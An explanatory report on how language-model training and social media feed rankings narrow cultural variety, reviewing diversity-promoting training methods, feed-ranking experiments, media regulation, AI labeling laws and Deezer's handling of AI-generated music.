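Users might undo some of the gain. If people tend to prefer typical text, as the theory behind the method assumes, many users shown five jokes will choose the most familiar one.

### Rewarding variety in training

Developers can also pay the model for variety, so to speak. In one method, Diversified GRPO, the model writes eight answers to the same request. A scoring model rates the quality of each, and software measures how far each is from the other seven. The reward is

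reward = quality × average distance from the other answers

A polished answer that resembles all the others might get a reward of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, nonsense might get 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, and a good answer with a different idea might get 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

Albalak and colleagues argue that rewarding an original answer makes the model repeat it, so the answer stops being original. They call this the creative paradox. Their alternative, creative priming, leaves the answering model unchanged and trains a second model to write a short hint for each request. The second model is rewarded when its hints lead to answers that are good, varied and unlike what the answering model would normally write. For a request to describe the first thing a time traveler notices, one hint suggested looking for an object that shouldn't exist in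 that era. Without the hint, the answering model described a shimmering futuristic sky. With it, the model described a carved obsidian tablet threaded with an impossible metal.

They compared these methods with a third, DARLING, which groups answers by meaning and rewards them for falling into different groups. The comparison used 100 requests with 64 answers each. All three versions in the table also earned a reward for departing from the original model's usual answers.

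| Method | Quality (out of 100) | Distinct answers | Distinct answers that are also good and unlike the original model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.5 | 18.1 | not applicable |
| Diversified GRPO | 77.3 | 33.4 | 7.6 |
| DARLING | 88.4 | 28.1 | 16.4 |
| Creative priming | 85.7 | 45.3 | 22.8 |

The last column matters most because it excludes unwanted variety. Diversified GRPO nearly doubled the number of distinct answers, but most of them were poor or too close to what the model already did. Creative priming did better, though quality fell by about five points. The improvement required training, since hints from an untrained model raised the number of distinct answers only to 20.

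Although the hint-writer had learned by guiding one small model, it also worked on four commercial models. With its hints, they gave 4.5 to 10 times as many distinct answers, and the quality of the answers rose slightly. A company could therefore place such a system in front of an existing chatbot without retraining the chatbot, though the system would have to generate a hint for every request. An AI judge graded the quality, and human readers might not agree with its grades.

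### Representing many viewpoints

When people ask about abortion or how to discipline a child, they need a fair account of the views people hold, rather than variety for its own sake. *Pluralistic alignment* is the attempt to build models that represent many viewpoints. Such a model might set out several views in one answer, adopt the viewpoint a user asks for, or give each view as often as it is held in some population.

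Ordinary preference training works against all of these if it reduces disagreement to a single score. If 60% of raters like one answer and 40% like another, a model that maximizes the score can learn to give the majority's answer every time. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human judgments on each answer or pair of answers, 31,250 in all, while most such datasets have only a few per item. The models that developers use to score answers in training agreed less well with people when the raters disagreed with one another, and also when people rated the answers as about equally good. Scoring models of this kind favor one answer over another that people consider about as good. Developers could try the obvious step of collecting more judgments per answer and training on the spread instead of the average, though this costs more.

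A simpler approach is to tell the model to answer as a member of some group. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compared such persona prompts with OpinionGPT, a system with separate modules tuned on text from different groups. The researchers counted how many of 193 survey questions each simulated group answered the same way every time. Summed across ten groups, their counts come to 98 with persona prompts and 25 with OpinionGPT. The model with no persona gave a single answer to 10 questions, and the persona prompts averaged 9.8 per group, so they did nothing to reduce the uniformity. The simulated liberals were the most uniform, giving a single answer to 17 questions.

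Tuning on a group's own words therefore looks like the better remedy, but the count only shows that answers vary, and they could vary in ways that no real group's answers do. Training methods also can't settle which groups to include or how much weight to give each, so someone has to decide.

### When more variety is worse

The obvious objection is that models are narrow because they are good. A base model's stories may be very original but messy. Karouzos and colleagues had an AI judge compare stories from the base version of Olmo 3 with stories from its finished assistants. The assistants won more than 97% of the time, despite having lost about 63% of the variety. The version that kept nearly all its variety did no better than the base model.

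Some apparent variety clearly comes from models failing at the task. The smallest models that Davey and colleagues tested looked very diverse in Japanese because they were writing gibberish. Phi-4 was the most unusual model in Parikh's census. Parikh checked 22 of its answers that no other model had given and found that 15 were valid. Most of the other seven were off the point, such as "barometer" as a kind of weather.

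For questions with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated the loss of wrong answers from the loss of different right ones. On one set of programming problems, only 38% of the lost variety was among correct answers, and the rest was among wrong answers, where the loss does no harm. On tasks that required following detailed instructions, 83% was among correct answers. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* makes a similar distinction between code, where uniform output often means efficient output, and opinions, where it means users see fewer views.

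The objection shows that more variety isn't always better, but it doesn't justify the current amount of narrowing, because "orange" is no worse an answer than "apple". The test scores may also be biased toward sameness. If raters mark familiar text as better, a good but unfamiliar story will lose to a good and familiar one, and the loss will be recorded as a drop in quality. Researchers could check this by asking people to read many stories from the same source instead of a single pair, since repetition only annoys readers when they can see it.

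### Do the gains reach users?

Parikh's census is the best available check on released models because it covers those on sale up to early October 2026. It tested them through a developer interface, without the instructions that a finished app would add. Most are still very uniform, and GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models have become more uniform over successive releases.

Some models, however, give more distinctive answers than others. Parikh scores each model in bits, where one more bit means that its answers are on average half as likely to come from the other models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score, 1.00, but some of Anthropic's later models scored higher, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 1.98. DeepSeek's v3.2 scored 3.23 and its earlier v3-0324 only 1.61, although both came from the same base model. Changing a setting can also make a difference. Among 25 models that let users turn off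 step-by-step reasoning, the average score was 1.54 with the usual settings and 2.10 with reasoning off.

These differences show that developers can change the amount of uniformity a good deal. But they are a weak precedent, because nothing suggests that Anthropic or DeepSeek was aiming for variety, and Claude Opus 5.5 went most of the way back, to 1.35.

Much less is known about what people write with help from these models. Several experiments suggest that the narrowing carries over. Parikh cites one in which writers with help from GPT-4 produced stories that were better but more alike, and Karouzos and colleagues cite another in which people who brainstormed with ChatGPT came up with less distinct ideas. But the tests of Verbalized Sampling and creative priming measured only what models produced. To find out whether the remedies help culture, researchers could randomly assign writers either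 an ordinary assistant or a more varied one, and compare the finished texts. The experiment would be fairly cheap, and a positive result would be more useful than another improvement in cosine similarity.

Developers have a commercial reason to want variety for some uses. A company that trains on its own models' output, or that uses AI to search for new drugs, loses money if every attempt looks the same. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had models write 1,000 mathematics problems, then trained smaller models on the problems. Problems written with ordinary prompts lowered the smaller models' average test score from 32.8% to 30.6%, while problems written with Verbalized Sampling raised it to between 36.1% and 37.5%.

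Developers have a weaker incentive to add variety to the chatbot that most people use. A user who asks for a wedding speech sees only one, judges it in isolation, and will often prefer the familiar version. Guests who attend several weddings notice that the speeches sound alike, but they are not the ones paying for the subscription. A developer could offer a "more varied" setting at little cost, and novelists might pay for it, but few people would turn it on. Changing the default would reach far more people, but companies have the least reason to make that change unless their customers start to complain that everything sounds the same.

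## Does changing what feeds reward change what spreads?

Companies that run social media feeds also have a commercial reason to keep their defaults, and they have much more advertising money at stake than chatbot companies do. But a feed is easier to change than a chatbot, because engineers can edit the formula they wrote to rank posts, whereas a language model's bias is spread across billions of numbers that nobody chose.

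### From predictions to a ranking

When someone opens a social media app, the recommender gathers posts to consider showing them and predicts how likely they are to react to each one in various ways. It multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results for each post and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top. In April 2023, Twitter's recommender used ten kinds of reaction, including replying to a post and staying on it for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). TikTok's recommender reportedly predicted how long people would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment.

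An invented recommender with only three kinds of reaction might use this formula:

score = 1 × chance of a like + *w* × chance of a reply + 2 × chance of lingering

The table shows what happens when engineers change *w*, the weight on replies, and nothing else.

| Post | Like | Reply | Linger | Score if *w* = 10 | Score if *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a political party | 8% | 6% | 6% | 0.80 | 0.26 |
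| Film review | 10% | 3% | 12% | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Lentil recipe | 20% | 1% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The attack comes first and the recipe last with the higher weight, and the order reverses with the lower one, although the user's tastes and the predictions don't change. The formula also counts a furious reply the same as a grateful one.

### Do people want what the ranking picks?

One defense of engagement ranking is that people's clicks show what they want. Milli and colleagues tested this in February 2023 with 806 American Twitter users. They collected the top ten tweets from each user's ranked feed and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed, then asked the user about all of them in mixed order.

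The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much scores typically vary. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.) Among political tweets, the difference was 0.75. Overall, users wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18. So the defense roughly holds for most content, but not for politics.

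An obvious remedy is to rank by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by picking, from each user's 20 or so tweets, the ten that the user most wanted to see. The resulting feed was happier. It was also less partisan, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other side, and hostility toward that side stayed about as common. A platform could choose from far more tweets and might do better, but asking users what they want seems to remedy anger better than one-sidedness.

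More recent audits of X (formerly Twitter) also find that it promotes hostile posts. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found that X's ranked feed showed left-leaning users 80% more toxic content than their chronological feed did, with no significant difference for right-leaning users. A study of 715 American users, described in 24matins' *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère* (2026), likewise found that the ranking favored posts that made people angry, especially Democrats. Replies seem to be part of the cause, because people reply to posts that annoy them and the system learns to show them more posts like these.

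### Switching the ranking off

These audits show what a ranking promotes, but only an experiment can show whether that changes people. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. These users saw quite different political content and used the platforms less, but their political attitudes and polarization did not measurably change. Related experiments that removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources also found no effect on attitudes.

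Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) offer a good explanation for these results in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In summer 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on opinions.

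The difference probably comes from whom people follow. The ranked feed introduced users to conservative activists, and some users followed them. Among users who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the ranked feed followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. People who later turn the ranking off still see posts from the accounts they followed while using it.

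Most participants in the 2020 experiments had presumably used ranked feeds for years, so the fact that nothing changed when researchers removed the ranking doesn't show that ranking never affected them. But the effect Gauthier and colleagues found comes from about 1,200 people who had already opted out of X's default feed, and who may be unusual in other ways. Neither switch affected how much people disliked the other party.

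If the explanation is right, changing a feed's formula may not undo the old formula's effects. A platform might also have to help users reconsider whom they follow.

### Reordering posts in the browser

Chronological order is a crude alternative, since it also removes whatever was useful about the ranking. Researchers test more precise changes without a platform's help by using a browser extension. It intercepts the posts the platform sends to a user's computer, passes them to a server for scoring, and displays them in a new order.

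*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that used this method on X during the 2024 election campaign. *Science* published the experiment in 2025. A language model checked political posts for eight signs of hostility to democracy or to the other party, such as support for political violence. For one group, the extension moved posts with at least four of these signs far down the feed. In a parallel experiment, it inserted extra such posts at random places in another group's feeds. All 1,256 participants kept their normal feeds for the first three days. The extension then altered these two groups' feeds for seven days, while two control groups kept their normal feeds.

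People who saw fewer hostile posts warmed toward the other party by 2.1 degrees on a scale from 0 to 100, relative to a control group, and people who saw more cooled by 2.5 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues compare these changes to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarization. But the estimates are imprecise, and the warming could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. People who saw fewer hostile posts were less angry while scrolling, but a survey after the experiment found no lasting effect on emotions. Beckwith writes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* that nobody knows whether the warmer feelings lasted.

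*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer test, which came from a competition of the same name to design better rankings. From September 2024 to February 2025, the researchers gave 9,386 people either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives on Facebook, X and Reddit at once. The table shows how each alternative changed an index of dislike for the other party.

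| Ranking | What it did | Change in polarization (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowered insults and outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | Not significant |
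| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible and politically varied sources | −0.044 |

Pooling all five, as the team had planned in advance, gives a fall of 0.027 standard deviations, or about 1.5 degrees on the thermometer. Trust in people in general rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. There was no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes.

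These effects are small, but the two experiments used different rankings and found similar effects, so chance is a less likely explanation. Stray and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which dislike fell by about one degree when people subscribed to news from the other side. Other attempts to reduce polarization have an average effect of 5.4 degrees, but most are single sessions that someone would have to repeat with each person, whereas a platform can apply a new ranking to everyone indefinitely.

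Another approach is to rank some accounts lower instead of judging individual posts. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment with Bluesky content in which a redesigned feed showed people less toxic political material without harming their overall experience. According to Kellogg Insight, the redesign only reduced the reach of the few extreme accounts that engagement ranking usually promotes. It didn't filter out controversial posts or try to balance political views. A platform might find this easier to defend because it doesn't have to decide whether each post is acceptable.

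### Ranking by agreement across groups

*Bridging* ranks content higher if people who usually disagree with each other approve of it. Suppose 95% of one party's supporters and 25% of the other's like post A, while 55% of each like post B. If the parties are the same size, A has 60% approval overall and B has 55%, so a popularity ranking puts A first. A bridging system might instead score each post by its lower approval rate, which puts B first, with 55% to A's 25%.

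X uses a more elaborate version to decide which user-written corrections appear under misleading posts. It infers who usually disagrees from their ratings of earlier corrections, so users don't have to state a party. Polis, an online tool for public consultations, uses bridging to find statements that opposing groups both support. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024) describes the success of such systems as varied. These systems are precedents, but they handle corrections and consultations rather than a main feed.

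The evidence for bridging in main feeds is weaker than its popularity among researchers might suggest. Of the five rankings in the six-month experiment, Diverse Approval came closest to the definition above, but it had no significant effect on polarization. Even that ranking used a language model to guess what average Republicans and Democrats would find valuable, without requiring approval from actual members of either party. Uprank Bridging rewarded a constructive tone rather than agreement, and had a significant effect only in the version that also ranked outrage lower. However, the differences between the rankings were too small to establish which works best.

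Bridging could also make culture more uniform. A strange poem that 10% of each party loves and everyone else dislikes would score 10, far below a pleasant photograph of a dog. Favoring what most people can accept may be worth the lost variety in political argument, but in art and jokes it could promote the bland content that critics of AI already complain about. A platform could avoid some of this by using bridging only for political posts, as Diverse Approval did.

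### What about the people who post?

Nearly all these experiments measure how readers' attitudes change over weeks or months. Cultural drift is a change in what people make and pass on, often over years, and either kind of change can happen without the other.

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that a feed's ranking acts as a selection environment for messages. It rewards some messages, people who post learn which ones spread, and over time the supply changes for everybody, including people who never use the ranked feed. A politician who finds that insults get 20 times as many views as policy proposals has a good reason to write more insults, even if no reader's opinion changes.

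Browser experiments can't detect changes in what people post, because a few thousand participants scattered across three huge platforms are too few to give anyone a reason to post differently. Audits may also understate the algorithm's long-term effect, because the chronological feed that Milli and colleagues used for comparison already contained tweets by people who had spent years learning what the algorithm rewards.

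Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarization more than their experiment did, partly because journalists and politicians would adapt to it. That is plausible, but people could also adapt in ways that undo the benefit. If a classifier rewards compassion and curiosity, marketers will learn to write advertisements that sound that way. All five rankings in the experiment also relied on language models to judge posts, which have their own biases, possibly including a preference for AI-written text.

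### Does personalization make everything the same?

There is little evidence about what people make. *Temperature Zero for Culture* (Leek, 2026) argues from theory that the more recommenders learn about us as individuals, the more alike our surroundings become. In its simulation, a recommender starts with 40 almost equally popular options, such as cuisines or genres. It predicts what people want, shows them more of it, and updates its predictions based on what they pick. Within a few dozen rounds, one option dominates.

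Such a collapse can happen, depending on the rule the recommender follows. Suppose two options have 52% and 48% of the picks, and people choose whatever they see most. If the recommender shows each option in proportion to its last share, the split stays at 52 to 48 on average. If it shows them in proportion to the *square* of that share, the leader's share rises to 54%, 58%, 65%, 78% and 93% over five rounds. Platforms can weaken this loop by reserving some places for new or rarely shown items, and bored users weaken it by looking for something else. The simulation therefore shows a possible mechanism but doesn't measure how strong it is on any actual platform.

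Leek's explanation for the collapse is less convincing. A system trained to minimize squared error will predict something close to the average for a person it knows little about. But more data about that person reduces its uncertainty, so its predictions should move away from the average. And if recommenders narrow different people's feeds to different things, each person sees less variety while culture as a whole stays varied.

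The real-world data come from Leek, who mapped 18,000 food businesses onto London's 640 high streets and compared the mix of cuisines on pairs of streets. On average, two streets shared almost half of their mix, and the quarter of streets with the fewest chains were the most distinctive. Leek connects this similarity to recommenders through companies like the bakery chain Gail's, which uses AI to find new sites that resemble its successful ones.

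This is reasonable evidence that chains are correlated with sameness, but chains were spreading long before anyone used AI to choose sites. The data also come from a single point in time, so they can't show that London's streets are becoming more alike. A better test would follow the same streets for 20 years, or compare cities where delivery apps arrived at different times.

### Who works on this?

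Probably thousands of people work on rankings inside companies, since rankings are central to how platforms make money, but nobody publishes a count. Most of them try to increase engagement, so they don't count as effort against this driver. The exceptions include people at YouTube, which has long used viewer satisfaction surveys in its recommendations, and at Jigsaw, a unit of Google that built the bridging classifiers used in two of the rankings and helped pay for those tests.

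Outside the companies, the field is small and well connected. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge received 21 entries in its first round, in spring 2024. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to reorder feeds by the values that posts express. That paper and the main experiments and audits by Milli, Piccardi, Gauthier, Stray and their colleagues have 62 different authors, including 44 from more than 20 institutions on Stray and colleagues' paper. With the 2020 election researchers, the Bluesky team and the many people who audit platforms, the field probably has a few hundred researchers. About as many people work on the narrowing of model output, but feed researchers have had more time to build shared tools and run large experiments.

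Newcomers can use those tools. Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) reports that Piccardi's team has released its code so that others can build their own rankings. There is also a practical guide to such experiments.

Recruiting participants is the expensive part. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024) estimated that testing one ranking would cost about $50,000. The project's *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update* reported that more than 250,000 people had started the screening survey, which yielded about 7,000 participants at $60 to $65 each. At that price, the final sample of 9,386 would cost about $600,000. A platform could run the same test on millions of users without recruiting anyone.

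### Only the platform can adopt a new ranking

Outsiders can show that a ranking works and still have no way to give it to the public. Browser extensions don't change the phone apps where people do most of their scrolling, and few people would install one without being paid. Bluesky is an exception because it lets anyone publish a feed that others can subscribe to, but it is much smaller than the platforms that matter most.

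Platforms may refuse to change what their feeds reward because a healthier feed could earn less. The 2024 version of Piccardi and colleagues' paper found no significant change in engagement. In the version that *Science* published, people who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts, as ScienceBlog reports, although they reacted slightly more often to the posts they did see.

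The six-month experiment was more encouraging. On average, the alternative rankings cut active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but raised it by 0.32 on X. X's own ranking apparently didn't maximize time on the site, so some changes may suit both its owners and its users. But time is only a rough guide to revenue, which outsiders can't see, and the owners of a platform with billions of users may care about losing even 20 seconds per user a day.

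Users are unlikely to force platforms to change their feeds. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones, but the heaviest users, who see the most advertisements, preferred algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%. Researchers at the University of Copenhagen who ran a similar experiment suggest that regulation may be necessary for this reason.

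Public embarrassment may sometimes be enough to make a platform change its feed. After the study of 715 X users came out in August 2026, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said the company had changed its ranking and cut the amount of anger-provoking content it recommended by roughly a factor of ten, according to 凤凰网's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率* (2026). X had made no formal announcement, and outsiders would need data from before and after to check the claim. If the claim is true, this is the closest precedent so far for outside research changing a major feed. Researchers who saved posts from before the change could then study whether people on X have begun to write differently, which is the kind of study the field most lacks.

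## What can media regulators and platform rules do?

If X has reduced the number of angry posts in its feed, it could reverse the change next month without telling anyone. Researchers can embarrass a company, but a regulator can order it to hand over data, change its practices or pay a fine. Governments have used such powers over radio and television for decades, partly to protect national culture from larger neighbors.

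Media regulations and platform rules can meet their formal targets without affecting cultural drift. A law can require a streaming service to stock a thousand Danish films, but people can keep watching something else. A useful rule has to change what people read, watch and hear as well as what is available to them.

### Who holds the legal power?

The European Commission enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, against the largest platforms. Ofcom regulates broadcasting, phones, post and online safety in the United Kingdom. Arcom, the French broadcasting regulator, enforces quotas for French music and coordinates enforcement of the DSA in France. The figures below come from the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), Ofcom's *Annual Report and Accounts* (2026) and the French Sénat's *L’Autorité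 de régulation de la communication audiovisuelle et numérique* (2025).

| Regulator | Money | Staff (full-time equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, DSA only | €46.1 million spent in 2025 | about 138 on supervision |
| Ofcom, all duties | £227.6 million budget in 2025/26, including £72.6 million for online safety | 1,665 on average |
| Arcom, all duties | €49.9 million budget in 2025 | up to 379 |

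At the end of 2025, the Commission supervised 22 platforms and two search engines, with about six people for each. The companies cover most of the cost through an annual fee. The Commission spent €15.7 million less on supervision than it had forecast, and its new staff arrived later than planned, so a shortage of money doesn't seem to have held it back. Arcom is more stretched. The Sénat counted 16 laws and other legal texts that had added to Arcom's duties in recent years, and Paoli-Lebailly (2026), in *France*, reports that Arcom asked for more resources in May 2026.

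These numbers are large compared with the few hundred researchers who study feeds, but little of the money goes to the drivers of cultural drift. Ofcom's most visible online work in 2025/26 was making pornography sites check their visitors' ages. It investigated nearly 100 services and issued 18 fines. The Commission paid €3.5 million for nine outside contracts on subjects including financial scams, gender-based violence, the protection of children and how recommenders work. The full budgets therefore greatly overstate the effort on ranking, but an official who already has the power to demand a platform's documents could do a lot with a small share of that money.

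### Quotas for songs and films

French law generally requires at least 40% of the popular songs a radio station plays to be in French, and half of those to be by new artists or newly released. Canada has had a quota for Canadian music since 1971. Radio quotas affect what people hear quite directly, because listeners can't skip a song without changing the station.

Stations can meet such a quota but defeat its purpose by playing the French songs at three in the morning or repeating the same few hits all day. France therefore counts only songs played when many people are listening. Since 2016 it has also limited the credit a station gets if its ten most-played French songs make up more than half of its French plays. But listeners who dislike the mix can now switch to a streaming app, where the quota doesn't apply.

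The EU requires on-demand video services such as Netflix to devote at least 30% of their catalogues to European works and to make those works prominent. In 2025 data from the European Audiovisual Observatory's *US works dominate European VOD availability*, European works made up 46% of the individual titles on offer in the EU, and American works made up 33%. But if we count a title once for every catalogue it appears in, the European share falls to 32% and the American share rises to 48%, because the average American title is in about twice as many catalogues as the average European one.

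Evidence is mixed on whether people watch European works in proportion to their share of catalogues. Council of Europe figures put European films at 32% of both catalogues and viewing time, and European television series, counted by season, at just under a quarter of both. American works had a larger share of viewing than of catalogues, while films and series from the rest of the world had a smaller one. An earlier study, described in the European Audiovisual Observatory's *30% of SVOD viewing time goes to content from the European Union*, found that European works had a smaller share of viewing than of catalogues. Cineuropa reports a similar gap for works from EU countries, with Poland and Spain as the only exceptions in the sample.

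None of these comparisons shows what the quota did, because they don't include services without a quota. A better study would compare services that were well below 30% before the rule and had to add European titles with services that were already above 30%. If viewing of European works rose only in the first group, the quota probably caused the increase.

There is good reason to doubt that it rose much. In the earlier study, films made in 2022 and 2023 were only 1% of catalogues but accounted for 25% of viewing time. A service with 700 American films that needs 300 European ones to comply could therefore meet the quota with hardly any viewers noticing. It could buy 300 forgotten European comedies from the 1980s for very little and spend the rest of its budget on new American thrillers.

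Prominence rules regulate what people see first. Ofcom has been writing rules to keep the programs of public service broadcasters, such as the BBC, easy to find on smart TVs and smart speakers. These rules are too new to have shown an effect on viewing. They are still a closer precedent for AI curators than a catalogue quota, because someone who asks a chatbot for a film may get three suggestions and never see a catalogue. A quota would have to apply to the suggestions, so a regulator would need to ask the chatbot a large sample of typical questions and count how many suggestions qualify.

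### What the Digital Services Act asks of feeds

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess, at least once a year, whether their services create certain serious risks, and to reduce any they find. It doesn't tell them what to rank highly. The risks include harm to children, elections and public health. Loss of cultural variety isn't on the list, but harm to the "pluralism of the media" is, so a researcher with good evidence that a feed was narrowing public debate could argue that it falls under that risk.

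The largest platforms must also offer a feed that doesn't use profiling (using personal data to predict what each user will like). This is probably less useful than it sounds, because users have to choose the feed and the heaviest users mostly prefer the algorithm. In the X experiment described earlier, people who switched to a chronological feed didn't change their opinions. The rule also doesn't require chronological order, so a platform could comply by showing everyone in a country the same 50 most-clicked posts, which would make culture more uniform than a personalized feed does.

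The right to data looks more valuable. Platforms must let researchers study data that is already public, and since October 2025 vetted researchers have also been able to request internal data. They could use it to determine whether X really made its feed less angry and whether people who post there now write differently.

Enforcement of the EU's Digital Services Act is slow. As EU Law Analysis (2025) explains, the European Commission can request information, open an investigation, issue preliminary findings and finally fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. A company can avoid the fine by making binding commitments to change. By the end of 2025 the Commission had opened 19 formal proceedings and imposed one fine, of €120 million on X. According to *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025), the breaches were a misleading blue checkmark, an inadequate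 public record of advertisements and a failure to give researchers access to public data.

None of those breaches concerned how X ranks posts. The Commission had been investigating X since December 2023, and in January 2026 it extended the investigation to cover the company's recommender more fully. Other cases deal mainly with protecting children. datalawgy's *DSA tracker #10* describes preliminary findings that TikTok's settings expose minors to bullying and unwanted contact. These cases are worthwhile, but they don't test whether a regulator can make a feed better for culture.

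Outsiders also have trouble learning from the cases. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, notes that the Commission presumes that the evidence it collects is confidential and didn't publish its decision on X. The public saw the decision because a Republican-led committee of the US House of Representatives released it. If the Commission published more of what it finds, other researchers could build on work that platforms have already paid for.

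### Labeling laws

Two large jurisdictions now require labels on AI-made content. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies that sell content generators to mark the output so that software can recognize it as AI-made. Anyone who publishes deepfakes, meaning realistic fake images, audio or video, must tell the audience that the content is AI-made. The same applies to AI-written text that informs people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Most of Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026, with a short grace period for generators already on the market.

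China's labeling rules took effect earlier, on September 1, 2025, and require more of platforms. Generators must add both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and mark the post as AI-made if they find it. They mark the post as possibly AI-made if there is no hidden label but the user says they used AI, and as suspected if they detect only traces of AI.

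Labels alone do not seem to limit the supply of AI-generated content. *Dans la confusion générative* (Guillaud, 2026) describes Chinese micro-dramas, melodramatic series watched on phones in episodes of about 90 seconds. According to Chinese state media, more than 120,000 came out in the first three months of 2026, and AI had generated 95% of them. The labeling rules had been in force for months by then. A production company said that five people could now make two hours of drama in a week for about $2,200, less than a tenth of the usual minimum cost. Viewers may avoid the labeled series, but with savings that large, producers would keep making them even if each one lost most of its audience.

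### Do readers care about the label?

For *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues collected AI-written versions of encyclopedia introductions, news summaries and persuasive paragraphs in the summer of 2024. They showed paid online workers a human version and an AI version side by side and asked which was better. One group of workers saw no source labels, another saw correct labels, and a third saw labels that the researchers had secretly swapped. The workers made 16,200 judgments in all.

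| Share of choices that went to the human-written text | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia introductions | 49% | 65% | 32% |
| News summaries | 45% | 61% | 24% |
| Persuasive paragraphs | 49% | 64% | 32% |

The workers slightly preferred the AI text when nothing was labeled, but with labels they preferred whichever text was labeled "Human Generated", even if a model had written it. Swapping the labels shifted about a third of all choices, so the label mattered far more than the writing. The workers also couldn't tell the sources apart, and were wrong about which text was human about half the time, and 43% of the time for summaries.

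The effect is probably smaller in ordinary life. The workers were paid to compare two labeled texts, whereas someone half listening to a playlist may never look at the label. The workers also gave up nothing by choosing the human version, but a reader who needs an answer now might take the AI version and not care that AI wrote it.

It is also debatable whether such a shift would be an improvement. Someone who only wants a clear summary is worse off if a label puts them off the clearer of two. But many people care where a song or a love poem came from, just as they care whether a painting is a forgery, and a label helps them get what they want. Labels would therefore reduce cultural drift when people care about a work's origin, and could slightly increase it when they only want clarity.

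*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 80% of 9,000 people surveyed in eight countries said they wanted clear labels on both fully AI-made and AI-assisted music. Among those who use streaming services, 41% said they would like to filter out fully AI-made music, but 61% said they would listen to some at least once out of curiosity.

### Deezer and the flood of AI songs

Deezer, the French streaming service that commissioned the survey, began detecting AI-made tracks at the start of 2025 and added visible labels that June. It also keeps these tracks out of its automatic recommendations and the playlists its editors compile. Deezer (2026) says listeners can still find the music if they look for it.

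AI-generated uploads to Deezer have kept growing. In July 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* (Belfiore, 2026) reported that AI tracks had exceeded half of a day's uploads for the first time. By October, Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). Deezer had removed more than 42 million such tracks from its recommendations between January 2025 and August 2026.

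Yet these tracks account for only 1–3% of streams on Deezer, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. Fraudsters upload songs and have software play them repeatedly to collect royalties. AI makes it easy to spread the plays over thousands of songs, so that no single song attracts attention. If 85% is typical, genuine listening to AI tracks makes up 0.15–0.45% of all streams. Deezer excludes plays it identifies as fraudulent from royalty payments and plans to delete tracks that are linked to fraud or that nobody has played for months.

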